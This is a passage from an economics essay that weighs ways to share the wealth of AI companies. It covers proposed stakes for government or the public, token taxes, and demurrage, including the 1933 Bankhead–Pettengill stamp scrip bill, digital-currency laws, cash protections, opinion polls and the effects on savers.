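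OpenAI discussed a 5% stake, a tenth as large in proportion. *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (Irish Times, 2026) described the talks in July as early. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) adds that Altman had suggested the same 5% for all the leading companies. Cellini values OpenAI's stake at $42.6 billion and had found no sign of progress by late October. Divided among all Americans, that is about $125 each, and a 5% yearly payout would be about $6 each.

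Anthropic announced its Public Benefit Fund in October. Its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) lists "direct distributions to specific populations" as one possible use. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) reports from the company's listing documents that Anthropic contributed about 847 million shares, or 5%, to the fund, worth some $75 billion at $88.91 each. Zinner explains that these Class N shares have the same claim on profits as ordinary shares but no general vote.

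The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, and for now Anthropic's board decides what it gives away. Anthropic therefore in effect owns shares in itself, and other shareholders lose nothing until the fund gives the shares or the proceeds to somebody else. Cellini points out that American private foundations must pay out 5% a year, but a company of this type has no such duty.

The board may add up to 2% more each time the share price rises 50% above the last milestone, starting from the $83 offer price, so the first milestone would be $124.50. If the board added the full 2% and the fund gave it all away, a founder whose stake had grown by 50% would still be about 47% richer. A yearly 5% levy would take far more unless the price rose 50% several times a year.

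Countries without large AI companies cannot easily take shares in them, but they may have something the companies need. A government that controls scarce grid connections, for example, could ask for shares in return for access. *A Piece of the Machine*, by the British MP Liam Byrne (2026), proposes a National AI Dividend Fund that would claim part of the gains where public money, infrastructure or data helped to create them.

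Any country could also tax the use of AI on its own territory. *Token Taxes* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a surcharge on sales of AI model output, which companies measure in tokens, or pieces of words. The tax would apply where customers use a model, wherever its data centre is. Officials would first check token counts from outside the company, then apply standard rates based on industry norms, and finally audit the company's systems from within.

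Korinek and Lockwood would charge a token tax only to final consumers, not businesses, which makes it a kind of sales tax. Customers would pay most of it if competition had already pushed prices close to costs. Owners would pay more if the company had wide margins and feared losing customers, but the tax would not take any of their shares.

In theory, a general consumption tax reduces existing fortunes because they can buy less. Korinek and Lockwood show that a tax at rate *τ* on all consumption is equivalent to taking *τ* / (1 + *τ*) of wages and of everyone's initial wealth, so a 25% tax is equivalent to taking 20%. But owners pay only when they spend. If the founder with $10 billion spends $20 million a year, a 25% tax comes to $5 million, or 0.05% of the fortune, and the founder can keep voting the shares.

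## Laws, courts and public opinion

Governments have usually banned local experiments with decaying money, as Austria did in Wörgl. In 1933 the US Congress considered issuing such money nationwide. Most of the rules and promises that European, American and British authorities have since made about digital currencies would rule out demurrage.

### The Bankhead–Pettengill bill

Irving Fisher drafted a bill for national stamp scrip, which Senator John Bankhead of Alabama introduced on 17 February 1933 as an amendment to an unemployment relief bill. Congressman Samuel Pettengill later offered the same text in the House. Under the provisions reprinted in Fisher's *Stamp Scrip*, the Treasury would have issued up to $1 billion in one-dollar certificates. Holders would have had to put a two-cent stamp on each certificate every Wednesday, the same weekly charge as on Fisher's local scrip, and any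 post office would have redeemed a fully stamped certificate. The government could therefore have spent $1 billion on relief and public works and recovered the cost from holders within about a year.

Local scrip had depended on merchants' willingness to accept it, but these certificates would have been legal tender for all debts and taxes. Any later contract clause refusing them would have been void. The Treasury would have had to stop issuing them once wholesale prices reached 80% of their 1926 level. In February 1933 prices were at about 60% of the 1926 level, so they would have had to rise by a third.

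Holders could also avoid the bill's weekly charge by depositing their certificates in a bank. Banks could charge two cents for each certificate deposited, the same as one week's stamp. A shopkeeper with 500 certificates could pay $10 to turn them into $500 in an ordinary account, which had no holding charge. The bill would have made money circulate faster, as Fisher wanted, but it would hardly have reduced anyone's savings.

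The amendment never came to a vote, and that Congress ended two weeks later. Champ reports that Bankhead and others later introduced similar bills, including one under which the Federal Reserve would have issued the notes, and that all of them failed. Gatch writes in *Local Money in the United States During the Great Depression* that Congress was sceptical of the plan and that some of Fisher's colleagues at Yale ridiculed his enthusiasm for scrip.

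Federal action probably mattered as much as these doubts. On 9 March the Emergency Banking Act made it easier for the Federal Reserve to issue currency, which relieved the shortage of cash. In June the federal government began to pay for unemployment relief on a large scale. Stamp scrip had also met opposition where people had tried it. Some merchants refused it, and unions distrusted it because coal companies had long paid miners in notes that only the company store accepted.

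American law allowed local scrip more freely than Austrian law did. Gatch explains that private notes were legal as long as they did not claim to be legal tender or promise redemption in money. Towns therefore often paid interest on their notes, which made the notes look like debt instead of currency. But about two-thirds of the states required employers to pay wages in legal tender, which in California forced barter groups to replace their notes with ledger entries. Oregon's supreme court stopped the city of Portland from using its bonds to guarantee Multnomah County's stamp scrip, because the scrip was not the city's debt. Holders of the scrip eventually got back a few cents on the dollar.

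### The digital euro

The European Commission's proposed regulation of June 2023 would bar the European Central Bank from making the digital euro programmable money. It defines programmable money as money whose units contain rules that stop them from being fully interchangeable. An expiry date is such a rule. The regulation would still allow programmable payments.

The EU's proposed digital euro regulation would ban programmable money. That ban might not cover a charge on whole balances, which would leave every unit interchangeable, but the proposal also rules out interest, and a negative rate is a form of interest. The ECB could not easily call the charge a fee either, because basic services would have to be free for individuals.

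The ECB would also limit how much each person could hold, so that people could not empty their bank accounts into digital euros during a panic. It has studied limits of up to €3,000. Even if lawmakers dropped the ban on interest, Gesell's 5.2% would then cost each person at most €156 a year, so a billionaire would pay no more than a saver with €3,000. In December 2025, national governments agreed a position in the Council that would put a ceiling on these limits and require a review at least every two years.

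Parliament and the Council began final negotiations on the digital euro in July 2026. EconoTimes' *ECB Urges EU Lawmakers to Complete Euro Cash and Digital Euro Rules* (2026) reports that ECB board member Piero Cipollone asked lawmakers on 10 November to finish by the end of the year. The ECB could issue the currency in 2029 if they adopt the regulation. A day later, Euronews' *Lagarde's early exit will not delay the digital euro, ECB says* (2026) reported that the bank expected no delay from its president's departure. But Coinlabs' *Euro digitale, l’UE rinvia l’accordo sulle regole* (2026) reports that the talks ended without a deal that month because access for people under sanctions and the cost of payments were still unsettled. Neither issue concerns interest or expiry dates. The ECB is preparing in the meantime, and published its *Digital euro progress report* (2026), subtitled "From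 vision to readiness", on 2 December.

### The United States and Britain

In January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that forbids federal agencies from establishing, issuing or promoting a central bank digital currency. The order would not stop the Treasury from issuing expiring vouchers through ordinary bank cards, as South Korea did. A later president could also revoke it.

The House of Representatives went further in July 2025 by passing the Anti-CBDC Surveillance State Act, 219 votes to 210. That bill would also bar the Federal Reserve from keeping accounts for individuals, which would rule out public accounts like those Anwar proposes. In March 2026 the Senate approved a housing bill that would ban a digital dollar until the end of 2030.

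In Britain, the Bank of England and the Treasury promised in January 2024 that they would not program a digital pound or see users' personal data, and that they would launch it only after Parliament had passed a law. Under their plans it would pay no interest, and the initial limit on each person's holdings would be between £10,000 and £20,000. On a £20,000 holding, Gesell's charge would come to £1,040 a year.

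### Protections for cash

Several countries have strengthened the right to use cash. Slovakia and Hungary have added a right to pay in cash to their constitutions, and in March 2026 Swiss voters put a guarantee of the cash supply into theirs. British rules in force since 2024 make large banks fill serious gaps in access to cash, although shops may refuse it. Federal law in the United States does not require shops to take cash, but New Jersey and cities such as Philadelphia and San Francisco do.

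The EU's top court has come closest to addressing demurrage. In 2021 it ruled in a case brought by two Germans who wanted to pay their broadcasting fee in cash. It held that creditors generally cannot refuse euro notes, because they are legal tender, and must accept them at full face value, though states may limit cash payments for good public reasons. This definition would be hard to reconcile with a €100 note that settles only €95 of debt after a year. The cash half of the EU package would write a similar definition into law.

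These protections would also limit a charge on bank accounts, because if cash keeps its face value, people with large balances can escape a high charge by storing banknotes. A government that wanted Gesell's rate would have to weaken the protections for cash while voters are asking for stronger ones.

### What people tell pollsters

The surveys below asked about different things, and none asked directly about Gesell's plan.

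| Survey | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ING, 2015 | About 13,000 people in 15 countries | What they would do if their savings rate went below zero | About three-quarters would take money out, and one in eight would spend more |
| ECB consultation, 2020–21 | 8,221 volunteers | Which feature of a digital euro mattered most | 43% chose privacy |
| Cato Institute, 2023 | 2,000 US adults | Whether they supported a CBDC from the Federal Reserve | 16% for, 34% against, 49% unsure |
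| Verasight, June 2026 | 1,690 US adults | Whether AI companies should transfer half their stock to a public fund | 69% for, 64% when the question named Senator Sanders |

Half of the Americans in the Cato survey had no opinion on a CBDC, but most formed one when they heard about possible uses. About three-quarters would oppose it if the government could control what people spent their money on, and nearly two-thirds would oppose it if the government could tax people for not spending during a recession, which is close to demurrage. Cato campaigns against CBDCs, and asking only about a drawback encourages opposition. The ECB's volunteers were not a representative sample, because people who worry about privacy were more likely to respond.

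The results for AI companies are far more favourable. Tilo (2026), in *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses*, describes Verasight's sample as nationally representative, which makes the margin of error on the 69% about two points. Support fell slightly when the question named Sanders, and Diamant (2026), in *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry’s economic benefits grows*, takes the small size of the drop as a sign that the idea appeals beyond his supporters.

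The comparison is somewhat unfair to demurrage, because Verasight asked about property that most respondents think belongs to somebody else, while the ING and Cato surveys asked about people's own money. Support for the stock transfer might fall if the question mentioned that pension funds also own AI shares, and support for demurrage might rise if the question offered each household an equal share of the proceeds, which would leave most of the poorer half of households better off. The Verasight result also doesn't show great faith in the state, since only 30% of respondents trusted the government more than leading AI developers to judge whether a model was safe to release.

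Swiss voters have rejected two related proposals. In 1951 an initiative from Gesell's followers on stable purchasing power and full employment lost by more than four to one. In 2018 about three-quarters voted against making the central bank the only creator of money, a reform similar to the full backing for deposits in Anwar's design. Both campaigns asked people to change a monetary system that seemed to be working, and Fisher faced the same difficulty once the banks had reopened.

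### Surveillance and control

With stamps, issuers could charge the holders of paper notes without knowing who they were, but a digital charge requires somebody to know each balance. Making the charge fairer by using a threshold to spare small savers would require the authorities to know more, since they would have to add up all of a person's accounts.

Critics also fear that officials would go beyond a small charge. The Cyprus Mail's *The digital Euro debate* (2026) describes a prank call in March 2023 in which Christine Lagarde, the ECB's president, said there would be a "limited amount of control" over the digital euro. She was discussing anonymity for small payments, not what people could buy. Still, a system that can deduct 5% from every balance could deduct 50%, or charge only certain people.

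One reply is that demurrage needs much less information than expiring currency. A charge on balances depends only on how much a person holds, not on who paid whom, and banks in many countries already report interest to the tax office. Engineers can also hide some of the data. In tests that Kiffmeister summarises, the Bank of England's Digital Pound Lab tried one-time aliases, which let someone pay without revealing a permanent identity. In principle, a wallet could use a cryptographic proof to show that its balance was below the threshold without disclosing the amount, though someone would still have to check that nobody held several wallets.

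Such designs cannot prevent a later parliament from changing the rules. But governments can already interfere with ordinary accounts. In 2022 Canada's government ordered banks to freeze the accounts of people involved in the truckers' protests, and a federal court later found its use of emergency powers unreasonable. The best protection is probably a law that fixes the rate and the threshold and that courts can enforce. Even so, a central bank would have more power to abuse if it could see and charge every account.

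### People without accounts, and savers

About 5.6 million American households had no bank account in 2023. If the charge applied only to accounts, they would not pay it, but they might also miss the equal payments, which are the main benefit for poor households. Post offices could make these payments in cash. If the charge also applied to cash, it could not exempt small holdings, because nobody knows who holds which notes. A cleaner with $500 at home would pay the same rate as someone with a vault full of cash. The equal payment would more than cover her $26 annual charge if it reached her. For people without reliable internet, the issuer could allow offline payments, which one firm in the Bank of England's lab has demonstrated.

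Pensioners have a stronger complaint. A pensioner who keeps $60,000 in a current account would pay $3,120 in the first year, and after ten years of Gesell's charge would have about $35,000 left. A threshold of $250,000 per household would exempt these savings. The pensioner could also move the money into a time deposit, which Gesell wanted to exempt, and get all of it back at the end of the term. An exemption for everyone over 65 would work less well, because rich families could put their money in a grandparent's name.

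Demurrage could reduce pensioners' income by lowering interest rates, even if they held no decaying money. At 4%, $100,000 buys a pension of about $7,360 a year for twenty years. If Gesell's charge lowered interest rates by 0.9 percentage points, as in Rehme's short-run model, the same sum would buy about $6,780 a year, or 8% less. Advocates can answer that the equal payments would make up the difference for most people.

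### Broken contracts

A saver who was promised their deposit back in full might regard a new charge as a breach of contract. In February 2025 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that banks could not, on their own initiative, charge negative interest on savings and instant-access accounts, because people open these accounts to preserve and build up their money. The court thought such fees could be acceptable on current accounts, but only if the bank's terms were clear.

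Legislatures have more freedom than banks. The Bankhead bill would have overridden only contracts signed after it became law. In June 1933 Congress went further and cancelled the "gold clauses" in existing contracts, which let lenders demand payment in gold or its value. One bondholder claimed $38.10 for an interest coupon of $22.50, because the dollar had lost much of its value in gold. In 1935 the Supreme Court ruled against him, five to four, because private contracts could not obstruct Congress's power over money. An American demurrage law would therefore have a good precedent, though a narrow one. The law would be easier to defend if it began after a delay, so that people could move their savings or renegotiate.

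### Who would oppose the law

Banks would fight any version that required them to back deposits in full, since they could no longer lend that money. Retired people and middle-class savers would pay much of the charge, and they vote in large numbers. Privacy campaigners would oppose the record-keeping. Stablecoin sellers would probably welcome the new customers. The poorer half of households would gain most from equal payments, but nobody has organised them around the idea.

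AI founders would have little reason to join the opposition. The charge would cost them a tiny fraction of their fortunes, and it might make their loans cheaper. A levy on shares would cost them much more, although some have supported a mild one. Diamant notes that in 2021 Altman proposed making companies above a certain size hand over shares worth 2.5% of their market value every year. Politicians who tried to limit AI fortunes with demurrage would therefore have to fight millions of savers over a measure that hardly affects the owners of AI, while a measure aimed at those owners has 69% support in a poll.

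### One country acting alone

If only one country introduced demurrage, investors would also move money abroad. Suppose the charge lowers its interest rates by 0.9 percentage points and investors expect this to last five years. Foreign bonds would earn about 4.5% more over that time. Investors would sell the country's currency until it was about 4.5% cheaper, when its expected recovery would make up for the lower interest. Imports would cost more, but exporters would benefit, and most economies could cope with a change of that size.

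People may fear that the government might raise the charge, or block transfers abroad to protect it, which would give them a reason to move their money before everyone else does. A fall in the currency could then seem to confirm their fears. Small countries whose residents already hold dollars or euros would be the most exposed. A small country would also have little chance of reaching AI fortunes, since most of the leading companies and their founders are American.

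A large currency area could manage demurrage better than a small one, because its residents do most of their business in its own money. The euro area is the obvious candidate, but no member could act alone, and the proposed digital euro rules conflict with demurrage. An agreement between the euro area and the United States would block the largest means of avoiding the charge. Without one, a saver in Frankfurt could still convert euros into dollar stablecoins by phone, and American issuers would profit from the inflow.
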